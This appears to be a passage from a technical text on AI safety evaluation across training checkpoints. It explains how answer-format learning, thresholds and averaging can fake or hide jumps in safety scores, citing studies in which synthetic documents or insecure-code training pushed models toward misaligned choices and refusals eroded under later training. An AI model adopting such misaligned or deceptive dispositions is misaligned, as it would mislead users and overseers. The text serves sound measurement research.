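An autonomous agent that needs 30 correct steps in a row to break into a network faces the same condition as an exact-match test, because one wrong step means failure. If its reliability per step rises from 0.90 to 0.98, its chance of success rises from 4% to 55%, so a gradual improvement sharply increases the real risk. Greedy decoding also has a threshold, since a small change in probabilities can flip the model's choice every time it gets the same prompt. If users sample at a temperature of 1, the same change might move behaviour only from 45% safe to 55%.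 Before calling a jump an artefact, a tester should check whether the threshold exists only in the test or also in the model's use.

A gradual cause is still useful to know about, because anyone tracking the agent's per-step reliability could have seen the danger coming while its overall success rate was near zero.

Averaging a continuous score across items can also hide a jump. In a 300-item test, the mean margin rises by 0.2 whether every item's margin rises by 0.2 or 15 items' margins rise by 4 and the other 285 don't change. If those 15 items are all about helping with weapons, the second case is much more worrying, but a plot of the mean looks the same in both cases.

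This kind of averaging occurs in real training runs. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) split the loss on individual pieces of text into components and grouped pieces whose components changed together. Some groups improved suddenly even though their ordinary loss curves were smooth. One of these groups involved predicting "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

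Averaging can also create an apparent threshold. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted questions by difficulty and scored them with a variant of the Brier score. As models got larger, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, while performance on the hardest fell and then rose. When the trends move in opposite directions, they can cancel out and leave the average flat. The average then rises sharply once both are rising. This is another reason to plot each kind of item separately.

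Even a jump under a continuous score doesn't prove that anything inside the model changed abruptly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually but together produced a sharp change in behaviour. They conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet has a general way to tell which jumps reflect a real change in the model's mechanisms.

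## Sudden shifts when a model learns the answer format

A model's safety score can shift abruptly for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the model learning to use the answer format. When a checkpoint that already predicts a lie in the sales-report story learns to express that prediction as "A" or "B", its score changes even if the prediction stays the same.

### From an answer to a letter

Symbol binding means connecting an answer option with its letter. In an example from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a model asked what colour corn is has to choose "yellow" and then connect it to the letter A.

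Models seem to choose an option and match it to its letter at different points in their processing. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reports that probes could identify the position of the winning option right after the model had read the last option, but the letter only later. A model could therefore choose an option but fail to match it to the right letter. An unsafe letter on a values item may reflect the model's leaning, a failure to use the answer format, or both.

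*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) measures symbol binding by reordering the options and checking how consistently a model picks the same one. The measure doesn't need a correct answer, so it would also work for questions about values. Models were more consistent when the prompt included worked examples, so how well a model handles the format depends on the prompt as well as on training.

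### A kink from combining two formats

Gu and colleagues plotted OLMo-7B-0424's MMLU scores over the course of training. The letter scores rose above chance after about 400 billion tokens and kept climbing, while the cloze scores were informative from early on but levelled off. The finished model scored 54.4% with letters and 42.4% with cloze.

The climb probably does not come from a sudden gain in knowledge of 57 subjects, because the cloze scores on the same questions do not rise in a similar way. Some of the final gap may still be due to knowledge that cloze scoring can't detect, for example on questions where the right answer is "none of the above".

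The OLMES rule of using the better of the two scores works well for comparing finished models. Applied to every checkpoint of one training run, it joins two different curves together. These numbers are invented:

| Tokens (billions) | Cloze | Letters | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34% | 25% | 34% |
| 400 | 36% | 25% | 36% |
| 600 | 37% | 33% | 37% |
| 800 | 38% | 41% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 48% | 48% |

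The combined score rises by 2 points, then 1, then 4, then 7. It starts rising faster between 600 and 800 billion tokens, when the letter score overtakes the cloze score. The model itself did not change abruptly at that point. It had started learning to use letters at least 200 billion tokens earlier, and its cloze score rose by one point, as before.

Evaluators still combine scores in this way. *No Second Run* (2026), which describes the training of a 30-billion-parameter base model, scores each checkpoint under several protocols and keeps the highest result for each benchmark. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the ranking of the protocols changed during training, so the combined curve can have a kink wherever the highest-scoring protocol changes. Keeping the highest result was meant to estimate the most the model could do, which is not what a safety score measures.

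### The same facts in six formats

The OLMo-7B-0424 result comes from one model on one benchmark. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed individual facts through the training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They asked for 230 facts of five kinds, such as capital cities and the locations of company headquarters, in six formats with ten wordings per format. They tested 105 checkpoints, 100 of them from pretraining.

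A fact counted as retrieved if the probability of the correct answer averaged more than 0.6, on a scale where guessing is 0 and certainty is 1. The model counted as competent in a format from the first checkpoint where it retrieved at least a quarter of the facts.

| Format | Example | First competent |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 70,000 steps |
| Fill in the blank | The same sentence with a gap to fill | 70,000 steps |
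| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 85,000 steps |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 99,000 steps |
| Negated multiple choice | "What is NOT the capital city of France?", with two options | 868,000 steps |
| Verification | "The capital city of France is Paris", true or false | End of the long-context stage |

The checkpoints were about 14,000 steps apart, and the first three dates in the table are from neighbouring checkpoints, so the true gaps between them could be small. The model learned the last two formats much later. Pretraining lasted about 1.41 million steps, and for more than half of it the model could name capitals but couldn't reliably pick out a city that wasn't the capital. It became competent at verification only after both pretraining and midtraining.

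At about 4.2 million tokens per step, 99,000 steps is roughly 415 billion tokens, which is close to the point where OLMo-7B-0424 began to answer with letters. But the two studies defined competence differently, so the match may be a coincidence.

The scale probably exaggerates how late the model learned the last two formats. A rescaled probability of 0.6 means an actual probability of 0.8 with two options, 0.7 with four options, and 0.6 for an open question. A checkpoint that always gave the right one of two options a probability of 0.75 would choose correctly every time but still not count as competent. Most two-option safety tests count how often the model chooses the right option, so they might show progress earlier.

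Elhelo and colleagues then tested whether a fact that the model knows in one format appears in the others as soon as it can use them. In symbols, if E(f, t) is the first checkpoint at which the model retrieves fact f in format t, the prediction is:

E(f, t) ≤ the later of (first retrieval of f in any other format, first competence in t)

For the smaller model, 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of a fact and a format that could test the prediction contradicted it. The rate was 50.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model. With a threshold of 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, the smaller model's rate stayed near half, but the larger model's rate fell to 33.5% at 0.8, where fewer pairs were testable.

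These failures include facts that appeared late and facts that never appeared. The definition of competence also makes some failures likely, because a format counts as usable even when three quarters of the facts may still be missing from it. The result is good evidence that format competence doesn't develop for all items at once, but weaker evidence about how long the delays last.

Knowledge also carried over better from sentence completion than from multiple choice. Facts the model could already complete in a plain sentence appeared on time in the other formats in 62% to 94% of cases. For facts it could already pick out in one of the two multiple-choice formats, the range was 3% to 42%, excluding verification. Much of the difference is probably because choosing from a list takes less knowledge than producing the answer.

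A further analysis estimated how much of the variation in the answers' log-probabilities came from the format and how much came from the fact. The "combination" column covers facts that are easier in one format than the separate effects of format and fact would predict.

| Checkpoint | Format | Fact | Combination | Wording of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 84% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
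| End of pretraining | 60% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| End of midtraining | 36% | 13% | 12% | 39% |
| End of the long-context stage | 12% | 22% | 18% | 48% |
| Final post-trained model | 3% | 35% | 23% | 39% |

The format's share fell from 60% to 12% during midtraining and the long-context stage, which together made up about 3% of the training tokens. A developer who plots a score in a single format against tokens should therefore expect much of the change to occur in that last 3%. These figures are for facts, and nobody has produced the same table for honesty or refusal.

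Models may store the same fact in different places for different formats. In finished OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models, Elhelo and colleagues found small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. In one set of results, on the official languages of countries, disabling such a set lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% in its own format and changed it by no more than 8% in other formats. If dispositions work the same way, a checkpoint's leaning when it picks a letter could be partly separate from its leaning when it writes.

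### Practice with the format brings the jump forward

If answering with letters is a skill, practice should make it appear sooner. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as using knowledge about a test's tasks in training, for instance by adding instruction data or question-and-answer templates to the pretraining data. This doesn't involve the test questions themselves, and they consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable.

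Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models and found that, for the same training compute, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. Around that time, developers had started to report adding instruction data to pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The older models improved much more, and the gap disappeared.

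Fine-tuning on 100,000 questions could have taught the older models some facts as well as the format. But a comparison without fine-tuning also suggests that the newer models' advantage came from the format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant advantage under cloze scoring but a large one when the same questions listed lettered options. On MMLU, which normally uses letters, their advantage disappeared under cloze scoring.

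Practice also lowered the amount of training compute at which the ability seemed to emerge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted a curve that stays at chance up to some amount of compute and then rises with its logarithm. Without practice, the older models' accuracy on MMLU began to rise at about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After practice on 64,000 examples, it began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, 17 times less compute and roughly the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. Practice also raised the share of variation in accuracy explained by a straight line against the logarithm of compute from 63% to 95%.

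Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not remove the jump on MMLU, as Du and colleagues had also found. A continuous score has no threshold, but it still depends on whether the model can use the answer format.

These were separate models, most of them finished, rather than checkpoints of one run. Within a single run, the closest match to their practice material is the question-and-answer data that many developers add during midtraining. Because this data is concentrated in one stage of training, a model could learn the answer format quickly.

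### A fixed leaning and a falling unsafe rate

The effect on a two-option safety test is simple to calculate. Suppose a checkpoint can use the format on a share c of the items, and picks the unsafe option on a share r of those. On the other items it guesses, and half of its guesses are unsafe. Then:

unsafe score = c × r + (1 − c) ÷ 2

The table shows the score for four fixed leanings as the checkpoint learns the format.

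| Items with format competence (c) | r = 5% | r = 30% | r = 50% | r = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.5% | 48% | 50% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 36.5% | 44% | 50% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 27.5% | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 18.5% | 36% | 50% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 32% | 50% | 77% |

In the r = 5% column, the unsafe score falls by 36 points while the leaning stays the same. A developer would probably conclude that training had made the model much safer. In the last column, the same growth in competence makes a model look more dangerous. Rearranging the formula shows why:

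unsafe score − 50% = c × (r − 50%)

While r stays fixed, learning the format moves the score away from 50% and towards r. The score changes gradually if c rises over most of pretraining, but jumps if c rises between one checkpoint and the next. It then stays at its new level, so the jump won't look like noise when later checkpoints are scored.

The figure of one half for guesses assumes that the tester runs each item in both orders, so that first-option bias cancels out.

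The formula also sets a minimum for c. Since r must be between 0% and 100%, c must be at least twice the distance between the score and 50%. An unsafe score of 9.5% requires competence on at least 81% of items, while a score of 45.5% requires only 9% and could come from any r between 0% and 45.5%. Testers can therefore learn very little about a checkpoint's leaning from a score near 50% unless they have measured its competence separately.

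Free generation can produce the opposite trend. If r stays at 30% across a series of checkpoints while c rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the letter score falls from 48% to 32%. If the share of coherent replies in free generation also rises from 10% to 90%, and 30% of the coherent replies are harmful, the free-generation score rises from 3% to 27%. The model then seems to become safer by the letter score and more dangerous by the free-generation score.

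Question-and-answer data can also interfere with free generation. During the trial runs in *No Second Run*, a model asked for a dinner recommendation instead wrote a multiple-choice question, "Does this sentence make sense?", and answered it. The developers traced this to poorly filtered synthetic questions in the training data. If a checkpoint did the same with the phishing request, most judges would label the reply safe.

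### When competence depends on the item

The formula treats r as fixed, but the items a checkpoint can handle early may differ from those it learns to handle later. Suppose we multiply the leaning d in the earlier margin formula by k, a measure of how strongly the model connects letters with options. The model picks the same option in both orders only if the absolute value of k × d is larger than the letter bias b.

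The table uses the four leanings from the earlier example of first-option bias (+2.0, +1.0, +0.5 and −0.5), with a bias of 0.4.

| Strength of connection (k) | Items with the same choice in both orders | Unsafe share of those items | Unsafe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 of 4 | None to count | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 of 4 | 0% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 4 of 4 | 25% | 25% |

The items with the strongest leanings become readable first, so r among the readable items can rise or fall even if no leaning has changed. Between the last two rows, competence doubles and an unsafe choice appears for the first time, but the score stays the same. So the curve can be flat even when the model's behavior has changed.

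### Applying the formula to *Alignment Pretraining*

The safety test by Tice and colleagues suits this analysis because it has the form the formula assumes. They did not analyse their results this way.

The 6.9-billion-parameter models were pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion, and their training data differed only in the text about AI. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 two-option scenarios from source material on AI safety. Some of the training sets included synthetic documents matching the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources, but none included documents matching the 1,503 drawn from textbooks. Each model answered every scenario with a letter in eight prompts, which covered four layouts with the options in both orders.

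Midtraining included the billion tokens of multiple-choice practice for all the models. Besides the four main models, Tice and colleagues trained some variants that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining and others that received them only in an extra billion tokens of training afterward. The table gives the rates of misaligned choices. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the base models' scores on the article questions.

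| Text about AI in training | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Lowest possible c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (unfiltered) | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 11% |
| Most text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 38% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 2% |
| Misaligned documents, midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 34% |
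| Misaligned documents, extra billion tokens | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 47% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 82% |
| Aligned documents, midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 88% |
| Aligned documents, extra billion tokens | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 98% |

Format learning is a poor explanation for the differences between the models, because they were all trained on the same kind of multiple-choice data. If c is the same for two models, the difference between their scores is c times the difference in r, so guessing shrinks the measured gap. The true gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained with aligned documents throughout would then be at least 35.5 points on the article questions.

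Format competence alone could produce that gap only if it differed greatly between the two models. If both had an r of 5%, the unfiltered model would need a c of about 0.12 and the other about 0.91. Nothing in their training suggests such a difference. After post-training, which included the multiple-choice data again, they scored 53% and 51% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

Guessing also cannot produce rates of 67% or 73%, because it pulls scores towards 50%. The true rates are therefore at least as high as the measured ones, and the late misaligned documents must have pushed the models towards misaligned choices, at least in this test.

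The unfiltered model's 44.7% is harder to interpret on its own, because the formula allows a c as low as 0.11. But the last model in the table is the finished unfiltered model trained on only another billion tokens, half of them aligned documents and half repeated midtraining data. Its score of 0.9% requires competence on at least 98% of the items. The unfiltered model could therefore probably use letters already, and its score seems to reflect mostly what it predicts, although it may have had weak leanings on many scenarios and followed a letter bias on those.

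Tice and colleagues make a similar argument about a personality test in which half of the options indicate a given trait, so random answers would score about 50%. The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They think the filtered model probably had a poor idea of how an AI system should behave, which pushed its scores towards chance. A model that has not learned to use the answer letters would score near chance too, even if it knew how an AI system should behave.

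Format learning could matter for changes during midtraining. Tice and colleagues scored the models every 2,000 steps, or about 8.4 billion tokens. If the multiple-choice data was spread evenly, the first interval contained about 170 million tokens of it, more than five times the 30 million in the practice set that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used. The models' competence with the format could easily have risen a great deal between the first two checkpoints.

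Most models reached their final misalignment rates early in midtraining. Tice and colleagues take this as some evidence that fewer synthetic documents would have been enough. For models that ended well below 50%, early format learning could instead explain part of the change. The variants that first received synthetic documents in midtraining were learning the format at the same time, so the curves can't show how much each contributed.

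Misalignment dropped within the first 2,000 steps in the model whose training included misaligned documents throughout. The drop is unexplained, and Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up that would account for it.

The simple formula for format learning, with a fixed r, doesn't fit the drop on the article questions. The score fell to about 51%, but when r is fixed, a rising c moves the score away from 50%. For format learning to cause the drop, r would have to fall as more items became readable. For example, the score would fall from 62% to 51% if c rose from 0.4 to 0.9 while r fell from 80% to 51%. The newly readable items in this example would need a misaligned rate of only about 28%. This could happen if the misaligned documents had created strong leanings on some scenarios, which became readable first, and had little effect on the rest.

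On the textbook questions, where the model ended at 40%, a fall from about 50% would fit the formula without this extra assumption. Other things also changed at the start of midtraining, including the mix of ordinary text, the learning rate and document length. Each model also comes from a single training run, and the standard errors of 1 or 2 points cover only variation between prompts.

The post-training results are just as odd. The same model had a lower misalignment rate than the unfiltered one (20.9% against 33.5%), while the two variants with late misaligned documents stayed above 42%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. All the models had the same post-training, so differences in practice with the answer format are again an unlikely cause.

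Tice and colleagues also tracked how often the models chose the first option. For most prompts the share was between 40% and 60%. This rules out a strong first-option bias but not guessing, because a model that picks letters at random also chooses the first option half the time. Counting the scenarios where each checkpoint picked the same action in both option orders would show how much of the early movement came from learning the format.

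## How to tell a scoring artefact from a change in the model

Suppose a safety score jumps by 18 points between two checkpoints and stays at the new level. The model's disposition may have changed, or the jump may come from the scoring program, a threshold, a bias toward certain answer letters, the model having learned to use answer letters, or noise. Most tests that distinguish these explanations take little compute, and some need only the files from the original evaluation.

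### What counts as a real shift

A model that learns to answer with letters has changed, but its disposition may be the same. For a safety test, a real shift is a change in the probability that the model's continuation is safe, given that it makes sense, over a fixed set of situations. The change should be larger than the noise between checkpoints and should not appear on harmless items in the same format. It should still appear when the scoring rule changes, such as with a second judge or reworded answers.

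Whether a model's disposition changed is a separate question from whether it changed suddenly. A threshold can make a steady drift appear as a single step in the score, in which case the drift is real and only the suddenness is an artefact.

*From Approximation to Emergence* includes the task distribution and the scoring function in its definition of an ability. By that standard, "the model became safer at 600 billion tokens" is incomplete until the developer names the test and the scoring rule. The book also treats a claimed jump as better supported if it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of items, and better still if researchers can remove or restore the ability by altering the model's internal mechanism. Few safety testers will run that last test, but the other checks are easy to do.

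### The tests in order of cost

| Test | Extra work | Explanation it rules out if the jump remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore stored outputs with one fixed protocol | Almost none | A change of judge, normalisation or stopping rule |
| Plot margin and answer mass beside the choice rate | None if the log-probabilities are on file | A threshold between two answers |
| Swap the option order | One more scoring run | First-option bias |
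| Score harmless control items | New items and a scoring run | Learning the answer format |
| Compare letter, cloze and generated answers | Sampling and a judge | A quirk of one format |
| Score neighbouring checkpoints | The whole test again for each | Checkpoint noise |
| Give every checkpoint the same format practice | A short training run for each | Unequal practice with the format |
| Repeat the training run with another seed | Up to the full cost of training | Chance in a single run |

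The first step is to rescore all the stored outputs with one judge prompt, one normalisation and one length limit, because evaluation code often changes during a long training run. A developer may update the judge, or keep the best of several protocols at each checkpoint. Rescoring removes these differences, but it can't undo a change of scaffold, because the model would have written different outputs with a different scaffold.

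Scoring the same text with a second judge is also worth the small effort. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model by counting replies with refusal phrases. They then scored one set of replies with both the phrase list and WildGuard, a trained classifier. The difference they studied averaged 9.3 points with the phrase list and 8.2 with the classifier, and it had the same sign on all five benchmarks.

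If the choice rate jumps while the margins move gradually past zero, the scoring threshold at zero explains why the jump is sudden. The tester should also check the margins item by item, because the mean can hide a large change on a few items. If the answer mass, the share of probability on the answer letters, rises from 0.1 to 0.9 at the checkpoint where the score jumps, the most likely explanation is format learning, meaning that the model has just begun to treat the prompt as a quiz.

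If the tester scores each item with the options in both orders, a change in letter bias raises the safe score in one order and lowers it in the other. The share of items where the model chooses the same answer in both orders also gives a first estimate of format competence, without any new items.

Letter scores, cloze scores and generated text tend to fail in different ways, so an artefact is unlikely to produce the same jump in all three. Comparing methods can also show that a finding depends on how the models were scored. When Lu and colleagues ranked their model versions by sycophancy, the ranking changed depending on whether they used raw log-probabilities, log-probabilities inside a chat template, or generated replies, so they drew no conclusion about sycophancy. For comparisons that continue into post-training, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) uses unfinished sentences as prompts,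 because both base models and tuned models can complete them.

Neighbouring checkpoints show whether a jump in the score lasts and, if the developer saved enough of them, how many training steps it took. The noise estimates described earlier determine how large a jump has to be to be distinguished from noise.

Training a second run from a different seed takes by far the most compute of these tests. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter runs. Restarting from the checkpoint before the jump, with the remaining data in a new order, takes less compute, but everything before that checkpoint stays the same. Even a jump that reappears in the second run may not be a change in disposition, because every run that reaches the same question-and-answer data will probably learn the answer letters at about the same time.

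### Harmless control items

A control item has the same layout as a safety item but nothing to do with safety. For the sales-report item, it could be this:

> An AI assistant has written a sales report about bicycles. Its user asks what the report is about.

A control item has the options "It is about bicycles" and "It is about boats", with the same labels, punctuation and "Answer:" line as the safety item. If scores on the control items jump at the same checkpoint as the safety score, the model has probably learned the format.

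The controls should be questions that every checkpoint already gets right in cloze form, so that wrong letters can't be due to ignorance. With two options in both orders, the share of items on which the checkpoint can use the format is then roughly:

c = 2 × control accuracy − 1

Putting this into the earlier mixture formula gives an estimate of the leaning r behind a letter score:

r = 50% + (score − 50%) ÷ c

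If the model gets 90% of the controls right, c is 0.8, and a safe score of 70% implies that r, the share of items it can read on which it picks the safe option, is 75%. If it gets only 52% right, c is 0.04, and a 1-point error in the score becomes a 25-point error in r. The controls can therefore show that an early checkpoint's letter score is uninformative, but they can't recover the model's leaning.

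Controls can also be too easy. A plain fact might have a cloze margin of 5 and a values item a margin of 0.5, and a model that is starting to learn the answer letters will match them to its preferred answers first on items with large margins. Scores on the controls would then jump a few checkpoints before scores on the safety items, and a tester might conclude that the later jump had nothing to do with the format. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing controls with margins about as large as those of the safety items.

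For free generation, the controls are harmless requests in the same scaffold. Alongside the phishing email, the tester could ask for an email inviting staff to lunch. If usable lunch invitations and usable phishing emails become more common together, the model has probably just become better at writing emails.

### Giving every checkpoint the same practice

A tester can train copies of all the checkpoints to use the format, instead of measuring how well each checkpoint already uses it. The tester trains every copy briefly on the same practice data with the same settings, scores the copies and then discards them.

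Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this method to compare older and newer base models, and they also tested it on a gap they had created themselves. They gave older models practice, which put them 8.6 points ahead of the unpractised versions on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. They then gave both groups practice, and each gap shrank to 0.6 points.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. They took 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, for five passes through up to 50,000 examples. Each time, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, which left 1,464 fine-tuned models.

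Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to test whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

| Rankings compared | No practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (short factual questions) and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Benchmarks and perplexity on recent text | 0.48 | 0.74 |

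Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The base models' perplexity before any fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.78 with their benchmark rankings afterwards, which suggests that the fine-tuning alone did not create this agreement and that much of the order already existed before it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using the method to choose between checkpoints during pretraining, though their 61 models were not a series of checkpoints from one run, and none of the benchmarks tested safety. Copying their design for a safety test would be a mistake, because training each checkpoint on scenarios labelled with the honest answer would teach it to give honest answers, and every checkpoint would pass.

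A safety tester needs practice data that shares only the format of the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found encouraging evidence that such data can work. On the lettered version of HellaSwag, practice on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks reduced the newer models' lead from 11.4 points to 0.9.

Heckel warns in *Test-Time RL Alignment Exposes Task Familiarity Artifacts in LLM Benchmarks* that suitable training data is often hard to find and that results vary with the data chosen. A tester can repeat the procedure with a second training set and check whether the safety curve keeps the same shape.

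### Whether practice changes the disposition

Fine-tuning may alter the disposition the tester wants to measure. Even narrow training can have broad effects, as when Wen and colleagues made some Olmo 3 checkpoints more likely to choose misaligned answers by training them on insecure code. Training on multiple-choice questions also teaches the model to predict someone who picks the approved answer, and in a quiz about the sales report, the honest option looks like the approved one. The model's score on the lettered options could therefore rise even though it still predicts a lie when it continues the story.

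Practice data that contains no AI assistants, moral choices or refusals should do little to change the model's predictions about them. The training is also short and identical for every checkpoint, and any side effect that is the same for all of them doesn't change the shape of the curve.

Giving every checkpoint the same practice with the answer format is reasonable but not enough, because identical training can affect two checkpoints differently. A tester can look for such effects by computing the cloze margins on the safety items before and after practice. If the margins barely change, the practice probably taught the format and little else. If they change a lot, or change more at some checkpoints than others, the letter scores after practice aren't safe to compare.

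Another option is to leave the model's parameters unchanged. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) train only ten vectors and place them in front of the input. For a 7-billion-parameter model, these vectors amount to about 0.0006% of the parameters. Erkan writes in a blog post about the paper that the training takes about 80 steps, or a minute and a half. The share of answers in the right format rose to between 90% and 100%, while the models' knowledge, scored without regard to format, stayed flat.

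One advantage of the vectors is that removing them restores the original checkpoint exactly. But they act as a prompt, and a prompt can change which character a base model predicts. The model's predictions about honesty may have changed even if its knowledge has not, so the check on the cloze margins is needed here too.

### Checkpoints that only looked alike

Practice and controls guard against false positives, but the main result of Lu and colleagues concerns false negatives, where a real difference goes undetected.

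The researchers started from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had seen 49 billion tokens, and trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each. Each copy got a single kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or safety text with harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. The researchers then gave all six the same supervised assistant training, which included examples of refusals.

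At that point the web version refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety version 88.2%. Lu and colleagues then gave both versions the same two kinds of further training, neither aimed at safety. One raised the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, and the other was reinforcement learning on arithmetic. The table shows how many percentage points each version's refusal rate fell, averaged over three benchmarks and three seeds.

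| Further training | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences scored by AI | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Preferences from human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | 18.2 | 10.5 |

The two versions learned the arithmetic equally well, so learning less doesn't explain why the safety version kept its refusals. The order of the data also mattered. In a separate comparison, versions trained on the safety text and then on another 500 million tokens of web text lost 50.7 points on one benchmark, while versions trained on the same two sets in reverse order lost 34.8.

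Three seeds are too few to prove that the versions were equal after supervised training. But the small gap favoured the web version, so it can't explain why the safety version later refused more. The pattern also appeared in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

The effect may be small in real training runs. The safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal when the extra tokens came to 1% of earlier training, but only about 0.5 points when they came to 0.0125%. The safety version also refused more harmless requests. The versions differed in how well they kept refusing, but a classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful their outputs were.

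Lu and colleagues compared these models after supervised training, so their result is only indirect evidence about scores on base checkpoints. It does show that two models can score nearly the same at one stage of training and differ after the next. Tice and colleagues saw something similar. Their model trained with misaligned documents throughout looked slightly worse than the unfiltered one as a base model, but clearly better after post-training. A flat curve means that this behaviour didn't change in this test. To learn more, a tester has to train the checkpoints further and score them again.

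The same training moved two similar models by different amounts, which also weakens the case for identical practice. Brief practice with letters is a much smaller intervention than training on 60,000 preference pairs, but the margins still need checking.

### Six checkpoints and two verdicts

In this invented series, a tester scores six checkpoints on two-option safety items, using each option order. The control column gives the share of harmless items answered correctly by letter, and the last column gives the share of clear generated replies that are safe.

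| Checkpoint | Safe choices by letter | Mean cloze margin | Controls correct | Generated replies, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 | 51% | 75% |
| 2 | 51% | +0.23 | 52% | 74% |
| 3 | 52% | +0.27 | 54% | 76% |
| 4 | 70% | +0.30 | 90% | 75% |
| 5 | 71% | +0.34 | 92% | 74% |
| 6 | 72% | +0.37 | 93% | 76% |

The letter score jumps by 18 points at checkpoint 4. Rescoring the stored outputs doesn't change the result. The score already averages both option orders, so a simple preference for A can't explain the jump. The new level lasts for three checkpoints, so the jump is unlikely to be noise.

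The cloze margin changes only slightly. If the margins have a standard deviation of 1 across items, the safe answer scores higher on 61% of items at checkpoint 3 and 62% at checkpoint 4. But the score on the controls rises by 36 points, which corresponds to an increase in c from 0.08 to 0.80. With a fixed leaning of 75%, the formula predicts letter scores of 52% and 70%, matching the tester's results.

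Generated replies stay at about 75% safe throughout. The jump is therefore a scoring artefact, and the model learned to use the answer letters between checkpoints 3 and 4. The rising margin may reflect a small, gradual change in disposition. With 1,000 clear replies per checkpoint, a change of less than about 4 points could easily go undetected in the generated replies.

Now suppose the letter scores and margins are the same but the other two columns are different.

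| Checkpoint | Controls correct | Generated replies, safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 51% |
| 2 | 93% | 50% |
| 3 | 92% | 53% |
| 4 | 93% | 74% |
| 5 | 92% | 73% |
| 6 | 93% | 75% |

The model could use the letters from the start, so learning the format can't explain the same 18-point jump. The formula now gives a leaning of about 52% at checkpoint 3 and 73% at checkpoint 4, and the generated replies change by almost the same amount. This shift counts as real, as long as the share of clear replies stayed steady.

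The cloze margin still only drifts, but it covers just one wording of each answer. The tester should score several other wordings to see whether their log-likelihoods changed. To find out how sudden the shift was, the tester would need to score any checkpoints saved between 3 and 4.

### When the tests disagree

Sometimes a real change appears only in generated text. Suppose the letter score and the cloze margin on a set of phishing items are the same at two checkpoints, but the harmful share of coherent replies rises from 20% to 45%. The tester should count the change as real if 85% of replies are coherent at both checkpoints, a second judge finds the same rise, and the lunch invitations are no better than before. The scores stay the same because the listed answers hold too little of the probability to reflect the change.

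Sometimes the cloze margin jumps instead, and the generated replies don't change. The model may have learned a stock phrase that happens to match the listed refusal. Scoring other wordings of the refusal would show this, because their margins wouldn't change. If the margins of all the wordings jump, the change may involve replies too rare to appear in the samples. That matters if the rare reply is, for example, working instructions for a weapon.

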